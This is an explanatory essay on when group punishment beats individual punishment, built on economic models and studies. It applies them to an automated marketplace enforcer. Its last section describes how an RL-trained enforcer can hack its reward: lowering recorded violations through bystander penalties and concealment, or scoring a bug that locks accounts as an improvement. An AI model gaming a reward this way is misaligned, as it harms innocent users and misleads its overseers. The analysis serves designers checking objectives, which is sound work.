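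If each additional penalty brings a greater loss than the last, punishing one person at random can be better than punishing everybody. Miceli gives the example of decimation, in which the Roman army executed one soldier in ten to maintain discipline. The Italian army did something similar in the First World War. Executing every soldier in a unit that ran away would also have been a powerful deterrent, but the army needed the men.

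Dillbary and Miceli also consider an enforcer that may punish only one person for each offense. Investigation then becomes worthwhile if the cap is below N × h. At the protest, with a $2,000 cap, fining one person at random gives an expected fine of $10. To raise this to $500, the enforcer would have to increase its chance of picking the offender from 0.5% to 25%. Because investigation costs money, the enforcer stops somewhat short of 25% and tolerates some offenses that a fine on 50 people would have deterred. A designer who imposes this limit gives up some deterrence but gives the enforcer a reason to find out who was responsible.

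### Giving wrongful penalties a cost

The other, older model is in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson 2004, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2007), which compares two strategies for a group of fixed size N. The enforcer can pay c(p, N) for a chance p of picking the offender and fine that one suspect an amount F, or it can skip the investigation and fine everybody an amount G. Each dollar that an innocent person pays counts as a social cost of σ, so wrongful fines do not matter at σ = 0 and count in full at σ = 1.

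The offender's potential gain b varies from case to case. When the aim is deterrence, social welfare under the two strategies comes to

W(one) = P(b > pF) × [A − h − (1 − p)σF] − c(p, N)

W(all) = P(b > G) × [A − h − (N − 1)σG]

P is the probability that the person offends, and A is the offender's average gain when they do. The terms with σ are the costs of wrongful fines. Fining a single suspect hits an innocent person with probability 1 − p, while fining everybody always hits N − 1 innocent people.

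Without investigation, p is 1/N, and the enforcer can compensate by setting F to N times G (Proposition 4). The offender then faces the same expected fine under both strategies, and the expected cost of wrongful fines is also the same. The two expressions are equal, so fining one person at random is exactly as good as fining everybody (Proposition 5).

Investigation can break the tie between group and individual punishment. At the protest, with σ at 1, fining all 200 people $500 costs innocent people $99,500 each time somebody does the damage. If the enforcer instead fines one suspect $1,000 and can identify the offender half the time, the offender's expected fine is still $500, but the average cost to innocent people falls to $500. If the potential offender goes ahead one time in ten, investigation saves $9,900 on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. In general, as long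 as some improvement over choosing a suspect at random is worth its cost, individual punishment is better than group punishment for deterrence (Proposition 6).

This result depends on σ being positive. When σ is 0, more accurate targeting saves nothing, because a larger fine can replace it at no cost. Individual and group punishment therefore do equally well, as in Dillbary and Miceli's first proposition when the cap is high enough. A positive σ also weakens Becker's case for catching few offenders and punishing them very severely. If some of the people caught are innocent, a lower p with a higher F means larger wrongful fines. Miceli and Segerson therefore find that the best fine is generally below the maximum.

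Whether individual or group punishment deters better could depend on a person's attitude to risk. At the same expected fine, someone who dislikes risk fears a small chance of a large fine more than a small fine that is certain, so individual punishment is the stronger deterrent. The group penalty is stronger for someone who enjoys risk.

Some experimental evidence suggests that penalizing an enforcer for false punishments need not weaken enforcement. In *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice*, Adamson and Rentschler (2025) varied how severely an officer was reprimanded for false punishments. Stronger reprimands reduced false punishments and did not change the amount of crime.

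### When the penalty has to fit the offense

Not every enforcer punishes mainly to deter. A teacher who disciplines a prankster may care most about a punishment that suits the prank. Miceli and Segerson represent this aim with a function B(s), the benefit to society of imposing a penalty s on the true offender. B rises until the penalty fits the offense and then falls, because an excessive penalty is also unfair. Since the offense has already happened, deterrence drops out, and welfare becomes

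W(one) = pB(F) − (1 − p)σF − c(p, N)

W(all) = B(G) − (N − 1)σG

The enforcer can no longer make up for a low chance of punishing the offender by raising the penalty. A fine of $100,000 for $500 of damage would deter well enough if only one protester in 200 had to pay it, but it would not fit the offense. Without investigation, the best penalty is the same under both strategies, and W(one) equals W(all) divided by N. If punishing one random person is worthwhile, punishing all N is therefore N times as worthwhile (Proposition 2 in their paper). Each additional person punished adds the same chance of punishing the offender and the same expected harm to the innocent.

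Miceli's later version holds the penalty fixed, which makes the comparison easy to calculate. B is now the benefit of punishing the true offender, and k is the cost of each wrongful penalty:

W(one) = pB − (1 − p)k − c(p, N)

W(all) = B − (N − 1)k

Suppose that suspending the offending seller in the warehouse is worth 1,200 and each wrongful suspension subtracts 50. Suspending all twelve sellers yields 1,200 − 550 = 650. Suspending one suspect who has a 50% chance of being the offender yields only 575, even with nothing deducted for the investigation. With an 80% chance, it yields 950 before that deduction, so individual punishment is better if the deduction is less than 300. With no deduction, the two options are equal at a 56% chance.

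The best choice changes quickly as k, the amount subtracted for each wrongful penalty, rises. At k = 0, suspending everybody is best however good the investigation is, because it always reaches the culprit and needs no investigation. At k = 100, suspending all twelve yields only 100, while suspending one suspect picked with 50% accuracy yields 550 before subtracting anything for the investigation. At k = 110, suspending everybody is worse than doing nothing.

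The fixed-penalty version also applies to the exclusion effect. Closing one account at random leaves the culprit on the site eleven times out of twelve, and if closure is already permanent, a harsher penalty can't make up for that. An enforcer that reduces fake reviews mainly by removing the people who write them, and loses nothing by removing others, does best by closing all twelve accounts. This holds even if sellers never learn of the policy and so don't change their behavior.

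Group punishment improves further if there is some probability q that the group will hand over the offender. Innocent members then suffer only when the group stays silent, so Miceli multiplies the harm from wrongful penalties by 1 − q. In the warehouse with k = 100, a 50% chance of a truthful report raises the value of threatening everybody from 100 to 650. But Miceli and Segerson point out that people under threat have a reason to name somebody, not necessarily the offender. The sellers in the warehouse cannot see one another's reviews, so an accusation without separate evidence might be little better than a guess.

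Miceli and Segerson think their results help explain why group punishment was common in ancient societies, which often punished for revenge and had no police to identify offenders. The Code of Hammurabi allowed a robbery victim who could not identify the robber to claim compensation from the city. The historical pattern fits the model, but Miceli and Segerson chose their examples to illustrate it, and many other things changed between Babylon and modern courts.

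### Why the two models give different answers

For deterrence, Miceli and Segerson conclude that group punishment is never better than individual punishment, while Dillbary and Miceli find that it is sometimes necessary. These conclusions are compatible, and they differ because of the cap and the weight given to wrongful penalties.

| Do wrongful penalties count? | Is the cap high enough to make up for poor aim? | Best policy for deterrence |
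|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | One random person or a group, with no investigation |
| No | No | A group, with no investigation |
| Yes | Yes | One suspect, after investigation if it is affordable |
| Yes | No | The maximum penalty, often on several people, or one suspect |

Miceli and Segerson let the fine on one suspect rise as high as deterrence requires, so reaching the offender more often never gives a group penalty an advantage. At the protest, the fine is capped at $2,000. The enforcer would have to find the offender at least a quarter of the time to fine just one person. Otherwise, it would have to fine more people or accept more damage. Dillbary and Miceli do cap the fine, but in Proposition 1 they give wrongful penalties no weight, so the enforcer never investigates.

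Group punishment has an advantage in the fitting-penalty model for much the same reason as it does under a low cap. In both cases, the enforcer cannot impose a penalty large enough to make up for punishing the wrong person most of the time. If it also cannot investigate well, it can reliably punish the offender only by punishing many other people too.

The marketplace's enforcer has a cap and a score that doesn't count wrongful penalties. If permanent closure is severe enough to deter sellers at a one-in-twelve risk, then under the deterrence model, closing one random account prevents as many violations as closing all twelve. If not, closing more accounts prevents more violations. In either case, closing all twelve has the greatest exclusion effect. Subtracting points for wrongful penalties would change the calculation, but with a low cap and poor evidence, a group penalty could still score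 better unless the deduction was large enough.

### Only one person might offend

Both models assume that only one member of the group is deciding whether to break the rule. Miceli and Segerson state this explicitly and set everyone else's gain from offending to zero. They contrast their model with economic studies of teamwork and pollution, in which every worker might shirk and every firm might pollute. Dillbary and Miceli say that their model extends easily to several culprits. That is plausible when several people have already broken the rule and the enforcer has to find them, but the problem is different when several people are still deciding.

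When only one of 200 protesters might offend, fining all 200 for an offense deters that person as well as a certain individual fine of the same size would, because that person is fined if and only if they offend. The other 199 have no decision to make, so the penalty cannot discourage them from obeying the rule.

Wrongful penalties can discourage obedience when people expect to suffer them whatever they do. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) explains that in standard theory, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. It shows that wrongful convictions do more damage than wrongful acquittals if people dislike risk or losses. Dillbary and Miceli ignore the effect of wrongful penalties on deterrence because they think it is probably very remote for most people. That may be reasonable for strangers at a single protest,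 but the sellers in the warehouse share an address for months or years, and any of them might post fake reviews. A threat to suspend all twelve gives a seller less than the full incentive to behave if any of the other eleven might misbehave.

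## Working out when a group penalty fails: every member may offend

A penalty deters a person only to the extent that breaking the rule makes them more likely to be punished. When every member of a group might break the rule, that increase depends on what the others do, so a group penalty deters members only as far as they trust one another to comply.

### The risk that one violation adds

Suppose n sellers share an address, and each posts fake reviews in a given week with probability q, independently of the others. The enforcer notices each seller's violation with probability d but cannot tell who committed it. If it notices at least one violation, it imposes the penalty s on all n sellers.

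A seller who complies escapes only if the enforcer notices nothing from the other n − 1. Each of them gives it something to notice with probability dq, so

risk if she complies = 1 − (1 − dq)^(n − 1)

If she posts fake reviews herself, the enforcer must also miss hers, which happens with probability 1 − d:

risk if she offends = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − dq)^(n − 1)

The difference is the risk that her own violation adds:

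added risk = d(1 − dq)^(n − 1)

The first factor is the chance that the enforcer detects her violation. The second is the chance that nobody else has already triggered the penalty. By Becker's condition, she offends if her gain b exceeds the added risk times s. If the enforcer penalizes only individuals, and never the wrong one, the added risk is a, the probability that it detects a violation and traces it to the right person. This probability doesn't depend on what the other sellers do.

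Suppose there are ten sellers, a batch of fake reviews is worth 0.3s to the seller who posts it, and the enforcer notices 90% of all violations but traces only 20% of all violations to the seller responsible. An individual penalty fails because the seller's expected loss is only 0.2s. The table shows how the group penalty performs.

| Chance that each other seller offends (q) | Risk for a seller who complies | Risk for a seller who offends | Added risk |
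|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2% | 15.1% | 91.5% | 76.4% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 95.7% | 38.5% |
| 30% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 5.3% |

At q = 0.02, an offender's expected loss from the threat is 0.76s, more than twice the gain, even though the enforcer cannot identify who is responsible. At q = 0.3, the expected loss is about 0.05s, so an offender gains by breaking the rule, and the group penalty is a weaker deterrent than the individual one that had failed. Even when the group penalty works, at q = 0.02, a seller who never breaks the rule loses her account in about 15% of weeks, although 98% of sellers at her address comply in any given week.

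### Two stable outcomes

If all ten sellers gain 0.3s from cheating, the tipping point is at q = 0.13, where the added risk is 0.3. Below it, every seller does better by complying, so violations become rarer and the added risk rises until everybody complies. Above it, every seller does better by cheating, so violations become more common and the added risk falls until everybody cheats and the enforcer suspends the whole address almost every week. In practice, a few sellers will break the rule by accident or have an unusually large gain, so the better outcome is near-universal compliance.

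Which of the two outcomes an operator gets depends largely on how common cheating is when the group penalty begins. This is a problem because operators usually turn to group penalties after individual ones have failed. In the example, individual penalties deter nobody, so q starts close to 1 and the group penalty doesn't deter anyone either. Suspensions would still keep sellers from posting while they lasted (the exclusion effect), but sellers who returned would have the same reason to cheat as before. To deter them, the operator would first have to convince each seller that the others were about to stop, perhaps with an amnesty and a well-publicized starting date.

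Doubling the penalty s only raises the tipping point from 13% to 20%. At q = 0.3, the penalty would have to be almost six times as large to deter. If all the others are sure to cheat, the added risk is about one in a billion, too small for any penalty under a realistic cap to deter.

Better detection can weaken deterrence. At q = 0.3, the added risk is 0.13 if the enforcer notices a third of violations and 0.05 if it notices 90%. The enforcer that notices less punishes the address in fewer weeks, so a seller's own conduct more often decides whether she keeps her account. Neither risk is high enough to deter a gain of 0.3s, but an operator cannot assume that improving detection without improving attribution will improve deterrence.

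Large groups are especially fragile. The tipping point falls from 13% for ten sellers to 2.5% for fifty and 1.2% for a hundred. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, similarly find that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones if an employer sees only a team's joint output. Their analysis of US survey data on workers is consistent with this.

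### Penalties in teams

Economists first studied group penalties in teams whose members can shirk unseen. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyzes the free riding that arises when a team simply divides up what it produces. Suppose each of ten workers can make an effort that costs that worker 4 and adds 10 to the team's output. If they share the output equally, each worker gains only 1 from their own effort, so nobody makes it, although ten efforts would produce 100 at a total cost of 40.

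Holmstrom's solution requires an outsider who does not have to pay out everything the team produces. The outsider pays each worker 10 if output reaches 100 and keeps it all if output falls short. A worker who shirks while the other nine work now saves 4 and loses 10. But a worker who expects even one colleague to shirk expects the team to miss the target, so working would cost 4 and earn nothing. Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring*, describe this as turning a free-rider problem into a coordination game, with one equilibrium in which everybody contributes and another in which nobody does. The same two outcomes are possible at the sellers' address.

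They also explain that the outsider matters because a team that has missed its target has no reason to destroy what it produced, so its members would not believe a threat to do so unless they had committed to it in advance. Nothing similar deters an automated enforcer scored only on violations, because suspending ten sellers does not lower its score.

Holmstrom's result assumes that workers are indifferent to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that the result does not generally hold for workers who dislike risk. For these workers, he describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member of the team when output is low. This contract can produce efficient effort in more cases than any other contract that leaves all the money within the team.

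### Charging for total pollution

Kathleen Segerson, who later developed one of the single-offender models with Miceli, applied this reasoning to farms that drain into the same stream. A regulator can measure the pollution in the water but not what each farm contributes, and the weather affects the total. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, a paper that became a journal article in 1988, proposes that every farm pay according to the total. If x is the measured pollution and X the target, farm i pays

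tᵢ(x − X), plus a fixed penalty kᵢ if x is above X

When pollution is below the target, the first part is negative and the farm receives money. The regulator can use the tax, the fixed penalty or both, and can set different rates for different farms. Each farm pays for the whole excess instead of a share of it. If an extra ton of pollution does $100 of damage, each of ten farms pays $100, so the regulator collects $1,000. That is far more than the damage, but it gives every farm the full incentive to cut its own runoff.

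The fixed penalty has the same weakness as a group suspension. A farmer who is sure that the neighbors will push the stream over the limit gains almost nothing by polluting less. Segerson addresses this by setting each penalty for an equilibrium in which every farmer correctly expects the others to do their part, but does not explain how they come to expect this. The tax avoids the problem as long as each farm's runoff simply adds to the total, because another ton then raises the farmer's tax by the same amount however much the neighbors pollute.

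A marketplace could copy the tax by fining all ten sellers for each batch of fake reviews it noticed, instead of suspending them all once. Cheating would then add the same amount to a seller's expected fines at q = 0.3 as at q = 0.02. But if no seller may lose more than s in a week, and the enforcer might notice ten batches, the fine per batch can be at most 0.1s. With 90% detection, a seller's own batch adds an expected 0.09s to her fines, much less than her gain of 0.3s. A low cap on penalties thus pushes an enforcer toward group penalties and also rules out the per-batch fines that would keep working when many members cheat.

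Segerson's scheme also requires the regulator to estimate what it costs each farm to pollute less, how much harm the pollution causes, and how each farm's efforts change the pollution level in the stream. In return, farmers can choose the cheapest method for their own land, and nobody has to inspect their fields.

### When members watch one another

So far, each member has decided only whether to break the rule. Members may also be able to stop one another, and most defenses of group liability rely on this. *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian 1989) starts from the observation that conduct that is hard for an outsider to observe may be easy for colleagues or neighbors to see. Varian's main example is Grameen Bank, which he describes as lending first to two members of a group, then to two more if the first two repay, and finally to the fifth. He cites a recovery rate of 98%, against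 30 to 40% for conventional lenders in Bangladesh. The lenders differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much the group contributed. The Philippine trials also found that default did not rise without group liability.

The added-risk formula also gives the value of monitoring. If a seller who complies learns that a neighbor is about to post fake reviews and stops the neighbor, she lowers her own risk of suspension by d(1 − dq)^(n − 2). With ten sellers and q = 0.02, this is worth 0.78s to her, so she has a strong reason to intervene. At q = 0.3, it is worth only 0.07s, because somebody else will probably trigger the penalty anyway. Members therefore lose most of their reason to police one another when offending is common, which is when policing is most needed. Even at q = 0.02, each seller would prefer that one of the others have the unpleasant conversation with the neighbor.

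Varian also finds that a principal (the employer, lender or other party who sets the terms) does better with a monitor who lowers the cost of good conduct by a dollar than with one who raises the cost of bad conduct by a dollar. Both make good conduct relatively more attractive, but lowering its cost also makes people more willing to take part. On the marketplace, a neighbor who shows a new seller how to get honest reviews would be more useful than one who threatens her.

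The legal scholar Daryl Levinson made the best-known general case for this kind of policing in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). He argues that a group penalty can make sense even if the members don't share the guilt, provided they are well placed to identify, monitor and control the wrongdoer and the threat gives them a reason to do so. Members of a small work crew may meet all three conditions, but the sellers in the warehouse meet none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes Levinson's proposal as troubling and group liability as unsuitable for most human communities, because they lack the necessary cohesion.

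Group members can control one another only if they have some way to make a wrongdoer suffer. *Group Lending under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000) summarizes a model by Besley and Coate in which group lending can reduce careless or dishonest borrowing, but only if members can credibly threaten a defaulter with severe enough social penalties. Colleagues who work together repeatedly have another way. In *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (Arya, Fellingham and Glover, 1997), paying managers for joint performance gives each a reason to monitor the others and a way to punish them, presumably by working less later on, which reduces everybody's pay. For the sellers who share an address, the equivalent would be to retaliate against a cheating neighbor by posting fake reviews of their own, which the operator does not want.

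Athenian history suggests that a group penalty is weak evidence that members policed one another. Most accounts of ancient collective liability treat it as delegated deterrence, in which the authorities leave the policing to the group. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* finds that such accounts explain only a small subset of Athenian collective punishments, and argues that most of these punishments worked by deterring offenders directly.

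### Joint liability in an evolutionary model

Wang, Su and Wang (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation with joint liability*, work out when peer punishment and a group penalty together can sustain good conduct. In their model, a lender offers a loan of size c to each of N borrowers, one after another. Cooperators repay the loan, defectors keep it, and punishers repay it and then spend money to fine the defectors. Once the lender has met m defectors, it refuses all remaining borrowers, including those who would have repaid. Between rounds, borrowers tend to copy others who earned more, and occasionally switch type at random.

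Let β be the total fine on a defector if everybody else is a punisher, γ the total cost to a punisher if everybody else is a defector, and δ = m/N the share of defectors that the lender tolerates. Over the long run, borrowers who repay make up more than two thirds of the population if

β − γ > 4c(δ − δ ln δ)

The formula assumes a large group in which differences in earnings influence copying only weakly. The table gives some values.

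| When the lender stops | Condition for repayment to prevail | Smallest fine β if c = 1 and γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At the first defector | β > γ | 0.30 |
| When defectors reach 10% of the group | β > γ + 1.32c | 1.62 |
| When defectors reach 30% of the group | β > γ + 2.64c | 2.94 |
| Never (no joint liability) | β > γ + 4c | 4.30 |

With the strictest lender, a fine only has to cost the defector more than it costs the punishers. A strict lender takes loans away from honest borrowers too, but defectors lose more because they would have kept the whole loan. For 100 borrowers with β = 2, Wang and colleagues calculate that peer fines alone have a negligible effect, joint liability alone sustains substantial repayment, and the two together bring defectors below 20%. In a second version, borrowers can also do one another costly favors, which gives defectors a further advantage. Joint liability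 alone then helps only slightly, and cooperation thrives only when both are used.

The same two outcomes appear here. In an infinitely large population, universal defection is stable however strict the lender is. In the other stable states, nobody defects and punishers make up more than c/β of the population (more than half when c is 1 and β is 2), which is enough to keep defectors out. A stricter lender widens the range of starting points from which the population reaches cooperation, but cannot guarantee cooperation.

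The model's most doubtful assumption for a designer is that the lender never mistakes an honest borrower for a defector. Wang and colleagues leave such errors to future work and note that they could matter a great deal. If the lender misjudges 1% of honest borrowers and stops lending at the first apparent defector, a group of 100 people who all repay has a 63% chance of being cut off by mistake. The condition β > γ also assumes that members can find and fine defectors, which the sellers in the warehouse cannot do.

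### Lying, colluding and leaving

Group liability can also turn members against the enforcer. In *The Case Against Collective Liability*, Dillbary (2021) considers cases such as a surgical team held jointly liable for a misplaced sponge and a family evicted because one member was involved with drugs. He concludes that collective liability can weaken people's incentive to monitor one another and lead those who know the culprit to keep quiet, lie or plot with others to lie.

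An offender may gain by paying a witness to stay silent. Suppose five members of a surgical team must split damages of $100,000, but the culprit alone would pay if somebody identified him. A nurse who saw the mistake would save her own $20,000 share by reporting it. The culprit would save $80,000 if she kept quiet, so he could cover her share, pay her another $20,000 and still be $40,000 better off. The other three would pay their shares even though two of their colleagues know who made the mistake. Loyalty may also keep witnesses quiet without a bribe. Miceli and Segerson suggest that members of small, close-knit groups may be especially reluctant to reveal an offender, and these are the groups whose members are best placed to know who the offender is.

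Members who do talk may name the wrong person. If the marketplace suspends only the seller whom the others identify, the group penalty becomes an individual penalty that relies on them to identify the offender correctly. With 90% detection and a gain of 0.3s, the sellers would have to name the right person more than a third of the time to deter fake reviews, and more often if honest sellers also risk being named. Nine sellers who want their accounts back can agree to blame the tenth, perhaps the newest or least popular, even without evidence.

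Collusion can start when the group forms. In one of Varian's models, a bank interviews one randomly chosen member and lends to the whole group if that person is a good risk. Good borrowers would normally keep bad ones out, but a bad borrower, who will never repay, can offer to share the loan with the others. If everybody receives the money at once, good borrowers refuse the bribe only if a loan of 100 lets them earn more than 200. If the bank lends to members in turn and stops after a default, a group of four considering a fifth member will refuse as long as the loan brings in more than about 133. Lending in turn therefore reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it. Once a group exists, its members also share an interest in hiding violations from the enforcer.

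People who dislike the risk can leave if leaving is easy enough. Segerson notes that a farmer can avoid the pollution charge by giving up farming, which limits how high the charge can reasonably be. In microcredit, Karlan and Giné warn in *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement* that group liability may put excessive pressure on borrowers and discourage good clients. Three years after a Philippine bank removed group liability from randomly selected groups, those groups were larger than the ones that kept it.

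At the sellers' address, a seller who always complies faces a 15% weekly risk of suspension even when q is 0.02. If a suspension costs her 100, she loses an average of 15 a week because of other people's conduct, so moving makes sense if the extra rent and trouble of a desk elsewhere come to less than that.

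## Checking whether the training objective rewards group penalties

An enforcer scored only on how few fake reviews appear loses no reward when an honest seller moves away to escape penalties for her neighbors' violations. A designer can often find gaps like this before training by examining the enforcer's reward, observations and available actions.

### Reward, observations and actions

Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, describe what they call the first use of reinforcement learning to reduce abuse on social networks. Their system, which Meta deployed on Instagram and Facebook, chooses what to do about accounts suspected of scraping, that is, copying users' data with automated software. They explain its reward with a simpler example about spam, in which the enforcer tries to minimize

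spam posts + w × honest posts blocked

The weight w sets how much a wrongful penalty counts, so that blocking one honest post is as bad as letting through w spam posts. If w is zero, no policy scores better than blocking everybody, since a platform without users has no abuse. *RLVP* (2026), which studies how to train AI agents with penalties, similarly warns that when penalties are the only training signal, the penalized agents do best by not acting at all. Simulated sellers trained that way would stop selling, and the enforcer facing them would get a perfect score.

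The reward in Meta's deployed system included two harms to users, lost days of activity and bug reports. In a two-week trial on Instagram in 2023, with about 546,000 accounts in each group, the system cut scraping by 59% compared with fixed rules, and accounts were active on slightly more days. An enforcer can therefore greatly reduce violations even when its reward accounts for harm to users.

A bug in an Instagram identity check showed why those costs matter. It left some accounts stuck, unable to complete the check. The system stopped choosing the check two days after the bug was noticed, because the costs had risen. If the reward had counted only scraping, the bug could have looked like an improvement, since a locked account cannot scrape.

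Harm to a small group can still go unnoticed in total costs. Wilson and colleagues give the example of "power users", honest people whose heavy use looks automated. There are so few of them that penalizing them too often hardly changes the totals. Eleven bystanders in one warehouse would be just as hard to notice in the figures for a whole marketplace.

An enforcer can respond to other people's conduct only if its observations reflect that conduct. Typical inputs for a system like Meta's include an account's age, its past penalties and the number of accounts using the same network address. If the inputs also include the number of recent violations at that address, removing it may not protect bystanders, because another input, such as a risk score from a separate program, may also reflect their neighbors' record.

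Meta's enforcer could temporarily disable an account, log it out or make its owner pass a check, among other actions. In these trials it acted on single accounts, but the general design also allows it to act on a network address, and blocking an address penalizes everyone who uses it. An enforcer limited to single accounts can still penalize a group by suspending its members one at a time.

### Three ways to a lower count

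Most enforcers are scored on the violations that somebody records, which may be far fewer than the violations people commit. The recorded number is

active offenders × violations per offender × share of violations recorded

If 50 active offenders each commit two violations per week and 60% of violations are recorded, the weekly count is 60. A group penalty can lower this count by removing offenders from the site (exclusion), by reducing violations per offender (deterrence), or by reducing the share recorded because people stop reporting violations or hide them better (concealment).

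A 20% fall in any one of these factors lowers the count from 60 to 48 and raises the reward by the same amount. Actual violations fall from 100 to 80 if the cause is exclusion or deterrence, but stay at 100 if it is concealment.

### Exclusion in a group of ten accounts

Suppose the enforcer has flagged ten accounts, one of which belongs to a repeat offender who would commit one violation a week. The enforcer's top suspect has a 0.4 chance of being the offender. Suspending only that account for a week prevents 0.4 violations and wrongs 0.6 people on average. Suspending all ten for a week prevents one violation and wrongs nine people.

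Let c be the price of a wrongful suspension, in violations. The two options are worth

best suspect: 0.4 − 0.6c

all ten: 1 − 9c

They are equal when 8.4c = 0.6, so c is 1/14, or about 0.07. Below that price, the group suspension wins.

| Price of a wrongful suspension (c) | Value of suspending the best suspect | Value of suspending all ten | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | All ten |
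| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.55 | All ten |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.10 | Best suspect |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | −3.50 | Best suspect |
| 1.00 | −0.20 | −8.00 | Nobody |

The enforcer can arrive at the same policy by deciding on each account separately and suspending whenever

q × v > (1 − q) × c

where q is the chance that the account is the offender's and v is the number of violations the suspension would prevent if it is. If the other nine accounts are equally suspicious, each has a 1 in 15 chance of being the offender's, and the rule suspends all of them once c falls below 1/14. At a price of zero, it suspends every account that the evidence has not completely cleared.

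Better attribution lowers the break-even value of c. If the best guess is right 90% of the time, suspending the group scores higher only when c is below about 0.011.

Long suspensions raise the break-even price. A one-year closure prevents 52 violations if it reaches the offender, so the group closure wins whenever c is below about 3.7. Suppose a designer charges three violations for each wrongful penalty, whatever its length. That price rules out suspending all ten accounts for a week but makes it worthwhile to close all ten for a year. The enforcer could thus satisfy a seemingly strict objective by choosing the harsher penalty. (This assumes that the offender cannot simply open another account. If that is easy, closures prevent fewer violations and the break-even price falls.)

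Setting a limit on total harm to users can also lower the weight an enforcer gives that harm. Meta's system adjusts its weights automatically to minimize abuse while keeping harm to users within set limits. If the harm is well below the limit, the system can reduce the weight on it and penalize more freely. In a marketplace with a high limit, the weight could fall below 1/14 without anybody deciding that it should.

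### Concealment

Suppose five sellers share an office, can see one another's work and together post ten batches of fake reviews a week. The enforcer records seven batches, three from buyers' complaints and four from colleagues' reports. It then starts lowering all five sellers in search results for each violation it records. The sellers stop reporting one another, and the count falls to three. The operator sees a 57% improvement, although the sellers still post ten batches a week.

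Group liability can also encourage reporting. Dillbary and Miceli recount the legal scholar Richard Posner's argument that it turned whole communities into informers in early societies where people had little privacy. The effect depends on how a report changes the reporter's own position. A medieval tithing could avoid a fine by producing the suspect, and the authorities usually knew of the crime already. In the sellers' office, the report is often what reveals the violation, so the reporter incurs a penalty by making it. An operator could change this by exempting anyone who reports a violation, though that would also reward false accusations.

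Members may keep quiet about misconduct even without a group penalty. Muehlheusser and Roider (2006), in *Black sheep and walls of silence*, model teams whose honest members dislike a colleague's misconduct but do not report it. An important reason in the model is that they benefit from cooperating with each other.

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) adds another reason for silence, using a model of hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Colleagues who believe a report may still stay silent because backing it requires them to give evidence, which exposes their own conduct to scrutiny. Protecting the whistleblower's job can then increase reports without increasing confirmed ones, because it doesn't protect witnesses. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who testify, modeled on leniency for members of price-fixing cartels. The paper supports the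 model with hospital scandals but does not test it statistically. The same reasoning would apply to a seller with a few doubtful reviews if a complaint about a neighbor led the enforcer to examine every account at the address.

In a milder parallel, some employers run safety programs that reward workers for low rates of reported injuries. In 2012 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found little research on whether such programs discourage reporting, though several experts thought some did. Experts cited by Insurance Journal (2012) said the risk is greatest when injuries are minor or easy to hide and the rewards are large. The US workplace safety regulator uses employers' own injury records to decide where to direct enforcement, so a workplace that hides injuries may also receive less attention.

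Nuisance ordinances provide better evidence. US cities use them to penalize landlords when police respond to a property too often, perhaps three times in six months. Many landlords react by evicting the household, including the person who called for help, so a victim of domestic violence can lose her home because of what her partner did.

*Silenced* (Golestani, 2022) studied these ordinances in 40 large metropolitan areas, using a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police. After cities adopted ordinances, assault victims were 13% less likely to report a crime in their home, but the survey showed no significant change in how often people were victims. In separate data from California, calls to the police about domestic violence fell by about 12%, which would have raised the reward of an enforcer trained to reduce those calls.

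The effect on violence itself is disputed. Golestani found an increase in killings by intimate partners. In *Nuisance Ordinances and Domestic Violence*, Kroeger and La Mattina (2024) compared 167 Ohio cities between 2000 and 2016 and found a decrease. They also found fewer recorded non-fatal assaults, which could mean less reporting, less violence or both. They object that many of the ordinances in the earlier study mainly targeted noise, litter and parties, whereas the Ohio ordinances specifically targeted crime. The two studies cover different laws, places and periods, so both could be right. The national survey is more direct evidence on concealment because it includes crimes that never reached the police.

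Concealment is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a higher reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) lists reward hacking among the recurring problems of moderation models trained with reinforcement learning, although it concerns how models judge content rather than how they penalize groups. A designer might miss concealment if the simulator records 60% of violations whatever the enforcer does. The problem could then appear only after deployment, when people can decide what to report.

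### How training changes the calculation

An economist can compare two policies after everyone has adjusted to them, but a learning algorithm only has data from training, and often uses only a short stretch of it.

Whether a training objective rewards group penalties can depend on the period its reward covers. Exclusion prevents violations from the first day of a suspension, whereas deterrence begins only when sellers notice the policy and change their behavior. Suppose that suspending whole addresses prevents 10 violations a week from the start. Tracing individual offenders prevents 4 a week for eight weeks, then 16 a week once sellers have learned that cheating is no longer profitable. After eight weeks, the group policy has prevented 80 violations and the individual policy 32. The individual policy catches up only in week 16, so an enforcer whose reward covers a shorter period learns to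 suspend whole addresses.

Managers in Ercole's model have a similar bias. A manager who expects to leave soon gives little weight to future harm from an uncorrected problem, and in the extreme case dismisses every report.

Meta's enforcer also has a fixed time horizon, and its predictions don't include how a penalty on one account affects other accounts. It can learn that a suspension stops the suspended account from scraping, but not that the suspension deters others. Wilson and colleagues left out these effects because modeling every interaction would take too many resources. They suggest optimizing long-term rewards in future work.

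*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that a learning program can correctly treat other agents as a fixed part of its environment as long as their strategies don't change, but not when they are learning too. Data from past suspensions have a related limitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that someone working from a fixed log cannot change the decisions that produced it. If a marketplace always suspended individuals, its log contains no direct evidence of how sellers would respond to a threat to suspend everyone at their address.

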